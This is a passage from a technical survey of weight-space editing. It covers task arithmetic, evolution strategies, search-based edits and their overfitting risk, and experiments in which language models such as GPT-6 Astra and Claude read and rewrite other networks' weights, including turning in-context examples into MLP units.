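Setting $\lambda = 1$ gives the fine-tuned model, and $\lambda = 0.5$ gives weights halfway between the original and fine-tuned weights. A negative value moves the weights in the opposite direction to try to weaken what the model learned in fine-tuning. The editor can also add the difference to another model, or add several differences together. All the information in the sum comes from the earlier fine-tuning.

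A short expansion shows when two differences, $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$, should combine well. To second order, the change in the error from adding both is the sum of the two separate changes plus

$$\tau_1^\top H\, \tau_2$$

where $H$ is the curvature of the error. This extra term is small if the differences use separate directions, or directions in which the error is nearly flat. The expansion says little about large steps. It also gives no assurance that subtraction will remove a behaviour cleanly, because a model can get worse at something in many ways, including by writing nonsense.

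In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, on the same four tasks in two ways and then mixed the resulting weights in different proportions. The two weight changes from fine-tuning were almost at right angles and very unequal in length, but accuracy changed smoothly from one model to the other, and some mixtures did better than both. Extending a change past the fine-tuned model ($\lambda > 1$) was riskier, because accuracy fell quickly for one of the two changes.

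It matters that both models started from the same original weights. Swapping hidden units does not change a network's outputs, so two networks trained separately can have similar units in different positions. Subtracting one network's weights from the other's would then compare unrelated weights.

### Searching with forward passes

Each of these edits has only a few settings to choose, such as a factor, a rank or $\lambda$. An editor with labelled examples can try different values and keep the best, without gradients. Random search draws the values independently. Differential evolution makes new candidates by adding the difference between two old ones to a third. CMA-ES draws candidates from a bell-shaped distribution and, after each round, shifts and reshapes the distribution towards the candidates that scored well.

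To reshape the distribution, CMA-ES has to record how every pair of numbers varies together. For all 494 million weights of Qwen2.5-0.5B, that record would have more than $10^{17}$ entries. The earlier uses of CMA-ES on language models that Qiu and colleagues list adjusted at most about 1,600 numbers.

Zeroth-order methods can change all the weights, because they estimate the gradient from differences between scores. The program draws a random change $\varepsilon$, with one entry per weight, and runs the model twice:

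$$\hat g = \frac{L(\theta + \sigma\varepsilon) - L(\theta - \sigma\varepsilon)}{2\sigma}\;\varepsilon \;\approx\; (g \cdot \varepsilon)\,\varepsilon$$

Averaged over many draws, this equals the true gradient $g$, but a single draw is very inaccurate. With $d$ weights, the typical cosine between the estimate and the gradient is $1/\sqrt{d}$, or about 1/22,000 for Qwen2.5-0.5B. The program can recreate $\varepsilon$ from a random seed instead of storing it. Qiu and colleagues say that MeZO, a 2023 method of this type, saved a lot of memory but performed no better than the alternatives.

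### Evolution strategies on whole language models

Evolution strategies average over more random changes at each step. Qiu and colleagues use 30 copies of the model, each with different noise $\varepsilon_i$, convert their scores to values $Z_i$ with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and update the weights by

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} Z_i\, \varepsilon_i$$

The score can be anything a program can compute, even just right or wrong. This works because the method improves the average score over a distribution of nearby models, and that average changes smoothly with $\theta$ even if the score itself changes abruptly.

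Qiu and colleagues compared evolution strategies (ES) with GRPO, a common gradient-based reinforcement learning method, on Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines given numbers to reach a target. ES did better on all seven models. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, repeated the comparison on two of the models and found the opposite. The table gives accuracy on Countdown.

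| Model | ES, Qiu and colleagues | GRPO, Qiu and colleagues | ES, Abdi and colleagues | GRPO, Abdi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 37.3% | 14.8% | 53.0% | 56.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.8% | 14.5% | 15.2% | 37.6% |

GRPO's scores differ far more between the two studies than the methods usually differ within either study, so which method ranks higher probably depends on GRPO's settings. Still, 30 random changes per step are enough to train more than a billion weights, which is remarkable.

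These changes are imprecise as edits, however. In Abdi and colleagues' tests, accuracy on HellaSwag, an unrelated common-sense test, fell by about 10% and kept falling after performance on Countdown had stopped improving. The total change to the weights was about 1,000 times as large as with GRPO. Hoy and colleagues found a smaller loss of unrelated abilities. After training on four tasks, the two methods had similar accuracy on them, but accuracy on MMLU had fallen from 77.5% to 73.8% with evolution strategies and risen to 78.3% with GRPO. But instruction-following improved by 2.2 points with evolution strategies and fell by 1.3 with GRPO. Qiu and colleagues had reported that evolution strategies changed a model's outputs less than GRPO did, but they measured this only on the task of giving short answers.

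Hoy and colleagues explain the large weight changes as a random walk. Most directions in the space of weights hardly affect the score, so the update along them is pure noise, and the noise accumulates. After $T$ steps, its squared length should be about

$$\frac{\alpha^2\, d\, T}{N}$$

With the experiment's settings of $\alpha = 0.00075$, 4 billion weights, 100 steps and 30 copies, the formula predicts a weight change of length about 87. The measured length after the first task was 87.3, compared with 1.0 for GRPO. Nearly all of the change was therefore noise, which did little harm at first because the model is insensitive to weight changes in most directions.

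More copies would reduce the noise. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* describes a method that uses low-rank random changes so that the copies can share most of the calculation, and uses it to train a small network from scratch with more than a million copies. By the formula, a million copies instead of 30 would make the random part about 190 times shorter, or roughly the length of GRPO's change, but each step would need 35,000 times as many evaluations.

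### Training a program to make edits

A search usually starts afresh for each edit. Malik (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Neural Model Editing*, instead trained a small network, the agent, to propose the changes. The agent receives the weights of one layer as input. In one version it multiplies each weight by a number between 0 and 1, and in the other it adds a number between $-0.05$ and $0.05$. It then receives the reward

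$$R = \alpha\,U + \beta\,O$$

where $U$ is the target model's accuracy on what it should keep and $O$ measures the behaviour to change.

In the first experiment, the agent had to make a handwritten-digit classifier stop recognising sevens. Accuracy on sevens fell from 89.6% to 0% with multiplication and to 0.06% with addition. Accuracy on the other digits rose from 92.8% to 93.5%, probably because the network could no longer mistake them for sevens. In the second experiment, the agent edited a toxic-comment classifier that had learned to associate words such as "black" with toxicity. Accuracy on a test for this bias rose from 55.4% to about 62%, and ordinary accuracy fell by about one percentage point.

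The target model needs no backward pass, but the agent learns by gradient descent, and its rewards come from labelled examples. The edited layers were also tiny, with 4,096 weights in the digit classifier and 32 in the other. In the main experiments, the agent made one edit and then started again from the same original weights, so it always received the same input. It in effect learned a good edit for one network, and Malik did not test whether it could edit another. When the agent made four additive edits in a row, accuracy on the other digits fell to 75%.

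### The YOLO26 study

Salem's experiments with YOLO26n provide the clearest evidence about the main danger of such searches. The searches adjusted the weights of selected parts of the network, within tight limits, and scored each edited network on the same 1,000 images. Salem then tested the best edit from each search on 1,500 other images. The table shows the average change in mAP, in percentage points.

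| Networks scored | Runs | Random search, searched images | Random search, other images | CMA-ES, searched images | CMA-ES, other images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5 | +0.15 | −0.11 | +0.11 | −0.03 |
| 25 | 5 | +0.19 | −0.07 | +0.17 | −0.06 |
| 50 | 3 | +0.20 | −0.07 | +0.20 | −0.06 |
| 100 | 2 | +0.21 | −0.11 | +0.25 | −0.05 |
| 250 | 1 | +0.23 | −0.13 | +0.28 | −0.12 |

More searching always raised the score on the searched images, but the gains didn't carry over to the other images, whose scores never rose on average. The decline on those other images is not steady, and the last row comes from a single run, so the table doesn't establish that longer searches do more damage.

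Salem also tested whether a language model could guide the search. A local copy of Google's Gemma 4 read summaries of the detector's mistakes and chose which parts of the network to change and within what limits. CMA-ES then searched inside those limits. A control program made these choices at random. On the searched images, the language model's choices did better than the random ones by 0.02 points with 8 evaluations, worse by 0.02 with 25 and better by 0.01 with 50. None of these differences was statistically significant ($p$ = 0.612, 0.369 and 0.694), but with only three to five pairs of runs, the test could have missed a small advantage. When Gemma proposed edits directly, without CMA-ES, the gains on the searched images were smaller than those from random search.

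The combined method improved on the unedited detector on the searched images, so without the random control the results would have looked better for the language model. Salem also found that an early program labelled as guided by a language model had only been adding random noise. Later experiments used real replies from Gemma, but only 53 of the 225 recorded proposals met the final rules for a valid edit. The result applies to a fairly small language model that chose among simple operations, and is weak evidence about stronger models that work with individual weights.

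### Selection on small samples

Luck alone could produce the pattern in the table. Suppose that no edit has any real effect and that each measured change is random, with standard deviation $s$. The best of $B$ candidates will still look good, and its expected gain grows roughly like

$$s\sqrt{2\ln B}$$

With $s$ set to 0.09 points, the average best result among 8, 25, 50, 100 and 250 candidates would be 0.13, 0.18, 0.20, 0.23 and 0.25. The gains from random search were 0.15, 0.19, 0.20, 0.21 and 0.23. Luck alone could explain these gains, though this doesn't prove that every edit was useless, since $s$ was chosen to fit. On new images the gains from luck disappear, leaving the slight harm expected from disturbing a well-trained network.

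Results on a larger model, YOLO26m, which has 20 million weights, call for similar caution. One search found an edit that gained 0.04 points on the other images, but the average gain over five runs, including that one, was 0.001.

LASER also searched many candidates, 504 for GPT-J, but its 11-point gain on CounterFact was measured on the 80% of questions not used to choose among them. A gain that large is easy to distinguish from luck if the sample is reasonably large. With 100 examples and an accuracy near 50%, the standard error is 5 points, and picking the best of many candidates makes the likely error larger. When Sreeram and colleagues chose LASER's settings using 100 examples, they got close to the original results on most datasets, but on FEVER, which asks whether claims are true, the gain shrank from 6.0 points to 0.2.

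The editor therefore needs a second set of examples for the final test, and can use it only once. Salem's 1,500 images do not fully meet this standard, because earlier phases of the project had already used them to compare edits. This second set adds to the data a search requires, even when the edit it finds is a single number.

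## Language models that edit another network's weights

In Salem's main experiments, a language model only chose which parts of a detector to change, and a search program made the changes. On 2 November 2026, Rikiya Takehi, Jayden Teoh, Alex Zhang and Omar Khattab at MIT published *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, in which GPT-6 Astra read the weights of other networks and wrote new values itself. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) summarises their eight experiments and repeats them with Claude Opus 5.5, mostly on newly trained networks and with grading rules fixed in advance.

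Four of the MIT experiments tested whether Astra could read networks. Astra correctly named the games that four small networks played and the shapes that three image generators drew. It used the middle layers of three small language models to name the language of their training text and find the attention heads that copy earlier text. It could tell which of two copies of Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model, had learned to agree with the user only after Takehi and colleagues let it inspect the models' attention patterns. In the other four experiments, Astra had to repair networks or write them from scratch.

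### The repair of Qwen3.5-0.8B

Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model from Alibaba, can write out its reasoning before it answers, but it tends to repeat itself until it reaches its token limit. In an early check, 85 of 96 answers reached the limit of 32,768 tokens, IT之家 reports. Takehi and colleagues loaded the weights into a Python environment and supplied practice problems from two maths training sets. Astra could analyse and change the weights freely, but it was limited to 50 forward passes and was not given the test questions.

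That budget allows more computation than the number of passes suggests. In Kundu's repetition, one "pass" was a batch of 64 practice problems. A language model runs once for every token it writes, so a batch of 64 answers with 5,000 tokens each takes 320,000 forward passes in the ordinary sense. The successful MIT session lasted about 20 hours, according to the Russian business magazine Инк (2026).

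Astra traced the repetition to one direction in the residual stream that the MLPs of layers 15 and 19 were adding to. It calculated the direction from the model's internal activations, then changed the outgoing weights of 64 units in each layer. Each unit has 1,024 outgoing weights, so the edit changed 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the model. On MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, the share of answers that hit the limit fell from 93% to 33.1%. Scores rose on two maths tests and on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions.

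| Test | Unedited (MIT) | Astra's edit | Unedited (Kundu) | Claude's edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 7.9% | 48.1% | 6.7% | 51.4% to 58.1% |
| GSM8K | 13.8% | 67.1% | 11.6% | 68.2% |
| IFEval | 21.0% | 62.3% | 22.2% | 54.2% |

Claude's range on MATH-500 covers budgets of 10, 25 and 50 batches, so most of the gain came within the first 10 batches. Claude did not find the direction that Astra had found. All of Claude's edits changed the last step of the edited model, which converts the residual stream into next-token probabilities.

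Takehi and colleagues released their edited model, and Syed (2026), in *A Bias in Disguise*, worked out what the edit does. If the columns of $W$ are the outgoing weights of the 64 units and $u$ is the direction, scaled to length 1, the edit is

$$W' = W - 6\,uu^\top W$$

A factor of 1 would make this the projection from the previous section. The factor of 6 reverses each unit's contribution along the direction and makes it five times as large, so a unit that used to add $u \cdot v$ now adds $u \cdot v - 6\,(u \cdot v) = -5\,(u \cdot v)$.

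News reports said the edit weakened the signal, which is true of the residual stream as a whole. On looping text, the cosine between the stream and $u$ fell from 0.214 to 0.065 at layer 15 and from 0.244 to 0.099 at layer 19. Presumably other units keep writing along $u$, and the 64 reversed units cancel most of what they write. Before the edit, the 64 units wrote 40% to 56% more along $u$ in looping text than in text that reached an answer, so the reversal is strongest when the model is looping.

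### Simpler ways to stop the loop

The Russian news report *«Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей»* (2026) notes that Takehi and colleagues used the same text-generation settings before and after the edit. That isolates the effect of the edit, but it doesn't show whether changing the settings instead would have worked as well. One obvious change is to turn off the written reasoning, and when Syed did this with the unedited model, it scored 41.0% on MATH-500.

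A switch could therefore have produced most of the 40-point gain with far fewer tokens. In Syed's reproduction, Astra's edit scored 52.1% with a limit of 32,768 tokens, counting only finished answers. It would have scored 27.5% with a limit of 16,384 tokens and only 6.7% with 4,096. Its median answer took 23,000 tokens. The settings also affect the starting score. With a limit of 4,096 tokens and without MIT's penalty on words already used, the unedited model scored 15.4%, about twice the MIT baseline.

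Another setting is the temperature, which controls how random the choice of the next token is. The model gives each token a score $z_i$ (a logit) and picks it with a probability proportional to $e^{z_i/T}$, where $T$ is the temperature. Part of Claude's edit scaled the model's final normalisation layer. Scaling it by a factor $c$ multiplies every logit by $c$, so the probability becomes proportional to

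$$e^{c z_i/T} = e^{z_i/(T/c)}$$

which is the same as sampling at temperature $T/c$. The MIT tests used $T = 0.6$, so a factor of 0.6 would raise the temperature to 1. Kundu tested the scaling alone and got 20.9% to 22.1% on MATH-500, about a third of the total gain, and nearly all of the gain on IFEval. The rest of Claude's edit changed the logits of the word "Wait" and of the marker that ends the reasoning. The program that samples the tokens could have done all of this without touching the weights.

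*Exploring Weight-Space Programming* (2026) prevents this by freezing the final normalisation and the output layer. Astra still found an edit of 1,023 weights that raised the MATH-500 score by 29.45 points, so changes to the rest of the network alone can fix much of the problem.

Gradient descent also fixes the problem quickly. Syed collected correct answers that the model had written with its reasoning turned off, rewrote them as finished reasoning, and trained only the weights with the largest gradients. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, training 140 weights raised the MATH-500 score from 15.4% to 39.0%. In another run, 50 examples and two minutes of training on one GPU were enough to reach about 40%.

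As a control, training 1,398 randomly chosen weights barely helped (16.3%), but training 139,750 gave 43.4%. An edit about as large as Astra's can therefore stop the loop almost anywhere in the network if gradient descent chooses the values. This makes the success of Astra's edit weak evidence that layers 15 and 19 cause the looping, and the measurements along $u$ are better evidence.

The gradient edits worked in a different way from Astra's. They concentrated on four channels in the first three layers whose activity hardly varies with the input. If channel $c$ has an average activity of $\mu_c$ and the edit changes its outgoing weights by $\Delta_c$, the layer adds almost the same extra vector at every token:

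$$b = \sum_c \mu_c\,\Delta_c$$

Qwen's linear layers have no constant terms (biases), so this is a simple way for training to create one. Syed checked the explanation with an edit that changed only the four channels. On 96 problems, the original model scored 11.5%, the edited model scored 42.7%, and the original model with three fixed vectors added scored 45.8%.

### Removing a fault and adding an ability

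According to IT之家, the MIT group thinks the edit removed an obstacle to an ability Qwen already had. One way to test this is to try the unedited model on the task under other conditions, such as different settings or help in the prompt. If it succeeds under any of them, the edit removed a fault; otherwise, the edit probably added an ability.

By this test, Qwen had a fault. It solved 41.0% of the problems with its reasoning turned off, and Astra's edit did not improve that score (37.2%). Syed also gave the unedited model reasoning that a gradient-edited copy had finished. In 94% of cases, the unedited model gave a probability above one half to stopping where the copy had stopped, so it could identify the end of an argument, but it rarely reached one by itself.

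The scores above 41% need a further explanation. Adding a half-strength gradient edit to Astra's edit raised the score to 62.2%, while using about half as many tokens as Astra's edit alone. The extra points most likely come from longer reasoning, which Qwen had learned in training but could seldom finish. Syed suggests that Astra's edit may also improve the reasoning itself. When the model with Astra's edit finished an answer, it was right 76.8% of the time, compared with 52.2% for the model with a gradient edit of 1,398 weights. But it finished fewer answers, and if those were mostly to easier problems, the comparison overstates its advantage.

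Takehi and colleagues also tried to improve Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops. Its score on MATH-500 rose from 6.8% to at most 7.7%. Claude did no better in Kundu's version, where the change was −0.8 points (95% interval −1.9 to +0.2). Gemma made ordinary mistakes in arithmetic and algebra, with no single local cause that an edit could remove.

Ok and Lee found something similar when they asked three language models to improve pretrained networks on science questions. In 48 of 87 runs, the editor changed less than 1% of the weights, and in 43 of those, accuracy stayed within one point of its starting value. These failures fit the obstacle reading, but they show only that the editors failed to add the ability within their budgets.

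### Controllers and players written by hand

An editor can add a behaviour for which it has a procedure. The MIT experiments include a network of 171,664 weights that drove a simulated car into a ramp, where it stalled. Astra changed 3.5% of the weights in a single reply, without tools, and the car then succeeded in all 1,024 test runs. As Kundu describes it, Astra added a separate path through a few units in each layer, which takes over at the ramp and switches off once the car has cleared it. The edit didn't correct the trained driving, which still controls the car the rest of the way.

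Kundu gave Claude a similar problem called MountainCar, in which a car has to swing back and forth in a valley to build up enough speed to get out. The trained network always pushed right and never succeeded. Claude noticed that its output was biased towards that action, and that the engine's force (0.001) is smaller than the pull of gravity (0.0025). It then turned one hidden unit into a detector for the direction of travel:

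$$h = \tanh(1000\,v)$$

Tanh maps any number to between −1 and 1, so $h$ is close to 1 when the car moves right at almost any speed and close to −1 when it moves left. Claude connected this unit to the outputs strongly enough to outweigh the rest of the network, so the network pushed the car in whichever direction it was already moving. All five attempts succeeded in at least 99.9% of the 1,024 test runs.

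In the second case, the network controlled a lunar lander that hovered and never landed. Claude recalled a landing program that comes with the simulator and rebuilt it inside the network. The best of five attempts landed between the flags in 85.6% of runs, compared with 80.3% for the original program. In nine of the ten edits across both cases, Claude replaced the trained units by disconnecting them or making them irrelevant, so it didn't need to know what they did.

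Claude does not always work this way. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026), in which written weights steer a real tractor, cites a study by Lehmann with the opposite pattern. In Lehmann's study, Astra rebuilt game-playing networks, while Claude made small edits.

Takehi and colleagues also asked Astra to write whole networks for simple video games from the rules and source code, without running them. They compared these networks' scores with those of networks trained by PPO, a standard method that uses gradients and trial games.

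| Game | Astra | PPO, 100 million steps | PPO, 500 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 517.4 | 15.8 | 25.3 |
| Seaquest | 53.1 | 5.6 | 88.9 |
| Asterix | 53.2 | 25.8 | 55.2 |

Astra won all three comparisons with the shorter training, but the longer training overtook it on Seaquest and, narrowly, on Asterix.

Kundu's versions show how little of a network such a player may need. To balance a pole on a moving cart, Claude used six non-zero numbers out of 4,610. They calculate

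$$s = 1.0\,x + 1.7\,\dot{x} + 19\,\theta + 3.5\,\dot{\theta}$$

from the cart's position $x$, the pole's angle $\theta$ and their rates of change, and the sign of $s$ decides which way to push. This is a textbook controller, and it got a perfect score in all three attempts. Every network that Claude edited or wrote without feedback in these control tasks implements a known strategy.

Claude did much worse where it knew no good formula. In Acrobot, a two-part pendulum has to swing up, and scores are negative, with higher being better. Without feedback, Claude's best network scored −172.8, while PPO reached −90.8 after only 100,000 steps. With feedback from 25 batches of 32 practice attempts, Claude reached −83.2.

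Astra wrote a network of about 1.5 million weights to play Go on a small board. Without practice games, the network beat two small networks trained with PPO. After 50 batches of 128 practice games, it beat a network of its own size that had trained on 20 million games. Claude also wrote a Go network, which won 85% to 94% of its games against three opponents without having practiced, but Kundu had trained those opponents much less.

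A similar approach can give a language model new abilities. In *Don't Train It, Write It* (2026), Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code adds attention heads and MLP units to small open models. Each addition sits behind a gate that is exactly zero unless a trigger appears in the text, so the model's output is otherwise unchanged. Modules for six reasoning tasks worked in one model without interfering with each other. They added those specific abilities but did not make the model better in general. Because this method enlarges the network instead of editing its existing weights, it poses little risk to the model's other behaviour.

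The editor must state an ability as a procedure before writing it into weights. Gemma's algebra is harder to fix this way, probably because no short list of rules covers the mistakes a model makes across hundreds of varied problems.

### Understanding, recall and search

Fazl Barez, an AI researcher at Oxford University who was not involved in the MIT work, told the Hindustan Times that Astra's abilities probably came from training on earlier experiments in which people did the same thing. Kundu's results partly support this. For a version of Breakout in which the network's only input is the game's 128 bytes of memory, Claude recalled from published notes which bytes hold the positions of the ball and paddle. Claude wrote that it was working from memory and could not check these locations, but they were correct. The resulting network scored up to 51.2, compared with 27.5 for PPO after 10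 million steps, but the method would not work for a game without such notes.

Recall can't explain how Astra found the direction in Qwen, since no published notes would have contained it, but search might. Ahmed (2026) argues in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* that an editor may find an edit that raises a score by trying variants, without understanding the weights, though the paper's own tests cover only reading weights. Others can check how many variants Astra tried, because Takehi and colleagues published complete logs, including the code and test results, according to Root.cz's *AI už dokáže upravovat neuronové sítě bez jejich přetrénování* (2026). The repeated success with Claude rules out pure luck, but it doesn't confirm Astra's diagnosis, because Claude's edit was quite different.

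Telling the editor what is wrong is one way to separate diagnosing a fault from writing the fix. *Weight-space programming and mechanistic interpretability for model editing in particle physics* (2026) describes a network that classifies sprays of particles and can change its answer because of a single neutral particle with very little energy. Agents running Claude Opus 5.5 had up to 50 queries to repair it. They did better the more they knew about the flaw in advance, and those who knew its physical origin only had to write a given rule into the weights. This suggests that finding the fault is a large part of the difficulty. As with Qwen's looping, there was also a simple fix outside the network: dropping such particles from the input.

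Some edits have passed tests on new cases. *Can LLMs Debug Robots by Editing Their Weights?* (2026) tested edits to robot controllers on 765 reworded instructions that the editor had not seen. One edit improved the outcome in 48 cases and worsened it in 4, a net gain of nearly six percentage points. An earlier sample of 200 instructions had shown no significant gain, so effects of this size are easy to miss in a small test.

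The MIT results also led some observers to speculate that a future AI could improve its own weights in a runaway process. The Hindustan Times cautioned that the examples were relatively simple and that the edited networks were thousands of times smaller than Astra. Since then, *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) reported that an open model with 27 billion weights made itself more accurate and repaired a damaged copy of itself. The model used its own wrong answers and internal activity to choose what to change, and kept an edit only if the edited version did better than the original on the same problems.

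In *Self-WSP* (2026), Qwen3.5-0.8B edits itself in a similar loop, trying a fixed number of edits each round. It can't explore its weights freely as Astra could, and receives only information that a program calculated beforehand. Both loops select edits by testing them, so their gains, like those of Salem's searches, need to be checked on new questions. Neither loop is close to a runaway process, but the larger model's success shows that the editor doesn't have to be stronger than the network it edits.

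## What these editors write: in-context examples turned into weights

A language model can fail at a task when asked directly but succeed when the prompt contains a few examples. Given a word after "Input:" and a blank after "Output:", Qwen2.5-0.5B almost never supplies the opposite and usually copies the word instead. With sixteen pairs of opposites before the question, it answers correctly 94% of the time, because the examples bring out an ability the model already has. Skianis and Likas asked language models to write weight edits that would have the same effect as the examples, and compared the results with fine-tuning on the same sixteen pairs.

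### The in-context task vector

Much of the effect of examples passes through a single vector, as Hendel, Geva and Globerson found in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (2023). Given "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", a model answers "Yellow". They isolated the vector with two runs:

1. The model reads the examples followed by a dummy query, such as "Plum →", and the program stores the residual stream at the last arrow, partway through the layers.
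2. The model reads only "Corn →", and the program replaces the vector at the arrow, in the same layer, with the stored one.

The stored vector can't contain the answer for corn, because it comes from a run on plums. Across 18 simple tasks, the models in the second run kept about 80% to 90% of the accuracy they reached with examples, compared with 10% to 20% without the stored vector. The vector can also override examples. When the prompt contained past-tense examples and the program inserted the vector for "-ing" forms, the model gave the right "-ing" form 95% of the time.

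In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) traced the effect to a few attention heads. In GPT-J, they added up the average outputs of ten heads and inserted the resulting vector into prompts without examples. Accuracy on six tasks rose from 5.5% to 57.5%, counting only questions the model could answer with ten examples. The vector stopped working when they added it in late layers, so it presumably starts a computation that later layers have to finish.

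Nadaf (2026) adds in *Steerable but Not Decodable* that even vectors with more than 90% accuracy do not translate into any coherent set of output words. The vectors also worked best on tasks the model already did fairly well unaided, as one would expect if they trigger existing abilities.

Skianis and Likas define the in-context task vector as a difference between two sets of runs:

$$v = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{i=1}^{16}\big(h^{\text{with}}(x_i) - h^{\text{without}}(x_i)\big)$$

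Here $h$ is the residual stream in a chosen layer at the last token of the prompt, computed with and without examples before the query $x_i$.

### Storing the vector in one unit

The experiments so far add the vector while the model is running. An edit has to store it in the weights and make it appear only where it is wanted. The sparsest edits do this with MLP units, using $v$ as the value and a detector for the end of the prompt as the key. Skianis and Likas also wrote the method as a fixed script, with no language model involved:

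1. Run the sixteen inputs alone, then run each again with the other fifteen pairs in the prompt, and compute $v$.
2. Find a vector $k$ for which $k \cdot x$ is close to 1 at the last token of such a prompt and close to 0 everywhere else, including in ordinary sentences.
3. Pick a unit that contributes almost nothing in these runs and overwrite it.

The second step is a ridge regression, which has a closed-form solution. In its simplest form,

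$$k = (XX^\top + \lambda I)^{-1} X y$$

where the columns of $X$ are inputs to the layer, and $y$ is 1 for the last tokens of prompts and 0 for the rest. The inverse matrix plays the same part as $C^{-1}$ in ROME.

In Qwen's gated MLP, a unit with incoming weights $g$ and $u$ and outgoing weights $w$ adds $s(g \cdot x)\,(u \cdot x)\,w$ to the residual stream, where $s(z) = z/(1+e^{-z})$. The script sets $g = u = \alpha k$ and $w = v/(\alpha\, s(\alpha))$, with $\alpha = 5$. The unit then adds

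$$\frac{s(\alpha\, k \cdot x)\;\alpha\, k \cdot x}{\alpha\, s(\alpha)}\; v$$

which is exactly $v$ when $k \cdot x = 1$.

For example, if $k = (1, 0)$ and $v = (2, -1)$, both sets of incoming weights are $(5, 0)$. Since $5\,s(5)$ is 24.83, the outgoing weights are $(0.081, -0.040)$.

| | End of the prompt | Ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| Input $x$ | $(1, 0.3)$ | $(0.1, 0.9)$ |
| $g \cdot x$ and $u \cdot x$ | 5 | 0.5 |
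| $s(g \cdot x)$ | 4.97 | 0.311 |
| Activation, $s(g \cdot x)(u \cdot x)$ | 24.83 | 0.156 |
| Added to the residual stream | $(2, -1)$ | $(0.013, -0.006)$ |

On ordinary text, where the input has a tenth of the full overlap with the key, the unit adds only 0.6% of $v$. A rank-one update to a matrix would add 10%. The drawback of the multiplication is that an overlap of 2 would add about four times $v$.

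In Qwen2.5-0.5B, edits of this type wrote a median of four units, or 4 × 2,688 = 10,752 weights.

The key prevents most of the damage to the rest of the model. A version of the script that added $v$ on every input raised perplexity from 17.3 to 47.1 and lowered accuracy on other tasks by 26 points. With the key, perplexity did not change and accuracy on other tasks fell by 0.4 points.

Formulas can also turn a prompt into weights without measuring a vector for the whole task. *Learning without training* (2025) treats context as an implicit weight change. Suppose the attention part of a layer outputs $a$ for a token without the context and $a + \delta$ with it, and $W$ is the first matrix of the MLP. Then

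$$W' = W + \frac{W\delta\, a^\top}{\|a\|^2} \qquad \text{gives} \qquad W'a = W(a + \delta)$$

so the edited matrix responds to the bare token as the old one did to the token in context. But every token needs its own $W'$. *Transmuting prompts into weights* (2025) replaces these with one fixed change that fits a collection of examples as well as possible, again built from rank-one updates. Skianis and Likas tried a simple average of the updates, which reached only 13% accuracy. They did not run the fitted version, so the nearest rival that needs no language model remains untested here.

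### What the editors added

The script scored 84% on opposites and 90% on capitals, but 38% on translation into French and about 1% or less on doubling a number or adding seven. It averaged 59% over the six tasks, which also include past tenses. The language models averaged about 90%, mainly because they tried another method when the vector failed.

One alternative was to change how the target read the prompt. Gemini 4 Argon's edit for capitals copied the embeddings of "Country" and "Capital" (the vectors that represent these words at the input) into the tokens "Input" and "Output", so that the target processed every query as a question about capitals. For arithmetic, some editors wrote a calculation into the weights. With two of Gemini's edits, Llama-3.2-1B got every sum right, compared with 83% and 81% when it was given examples in the prompt. The shift these edits caused did not resemble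 the in-context task vector.

The editors' instructions did not mention in-context learning, but the editors used the term "task vector" or "function vector" in 95 of 138 runs, so they were most likely applying published research, not rediscovering it. Claude Sonnet 5 classified the runs from the editors' own explanations and labeled 89 as mainly injecting the vector. Nobody checked these labels by hand, but Skianis and Likas also examined the weights of 87 finished edits. Of these, 32 wrote units like the one above, 17 changed the values of a whole MLP matrix and kept its keys, and 38 changed embeddings or other matrices.

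The units worked as the explanations described. They added about 207 times as much to the residual stream on the task's prompts as on ordinary text, in a direction that closely matched the measured vector (cosine 0.96). The models' outputs alone would not have revealed this, because fine-tuned models agreed with the prompted model almost as often (81% to 83% of items) as the edited models did (83% to 85%).

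But the recognisable unit isn't always the part that works. Skianis and Likas applied the unit by itself for 47 edits of the first two types. It kept at least 90% of the accuracy in 37 cases, and in 28 of those it was the whole edit. In five others, all by Gemini, the edit contained the unit, but its other changes produced the accuracy.

### Against fine-tuning on the same pairs

Each task had 16 pairs for the editor, 30 more for choosing the settings of the fine-tuning methods, and between 114 and 190 test items. Skianis and Likas repeated everything with three random splits of the data. An editor could take up to 80 turns, or 150 for Gemini, which had finished only one of six runs within 80. In the table, the column for all runs includes unfinished edits, scored as the editor left them, and the last two columns cover only finished runs. The loss on other tasks is the average drop, in percentage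 points, on the other five tasks when the edited model does them with examples in the prompt.

| Method | Finished | Accuracy, finished runs | Accuracy, all runs | Only the 16 pairs allowed | New wording ("Q:", "A:") | Loss on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt | – | 89.3% | 89.3% | 89.3% | 89.1% | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 16 of 18 | 88.5% | 89.7% | 79.5% (one split) | 13.4% | 6.3 |
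| Claude Opus 5.5 | 14 of 18 | 90.4% | 80.5% | not run | 31.1% | 5.8 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 16 of 18 | 93.0% | 87.6% | 85.8% | 16.0% | 12.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 18 of 18 | 92.6% | 92.6% | 81.0% | 12.8% | 7.3 |
| Full fine-tuning | – | 86.5% | 86.5% | 86.5% | 56.0% | 11.1 |
| LoRA | – | 87.9% | 87.9% | 87.9% | 59.6% | 12.6 |
| Rank-one fine-tuning | – | 88.2% | 88.2% | 88.2% | 48.1% | 6.9 |

Finished edits were about as accurate as fine-tuning, and no difference remained statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. Including unfinished runs lowers Opus's average by about ten points, because two of its four unfinished runs left no working edit. It raises Fable's average slightly, but this is misleading because one of Fable's two unfinished edits for adding seven had raised perplexity to 873, though both were almost perfectly accurate.

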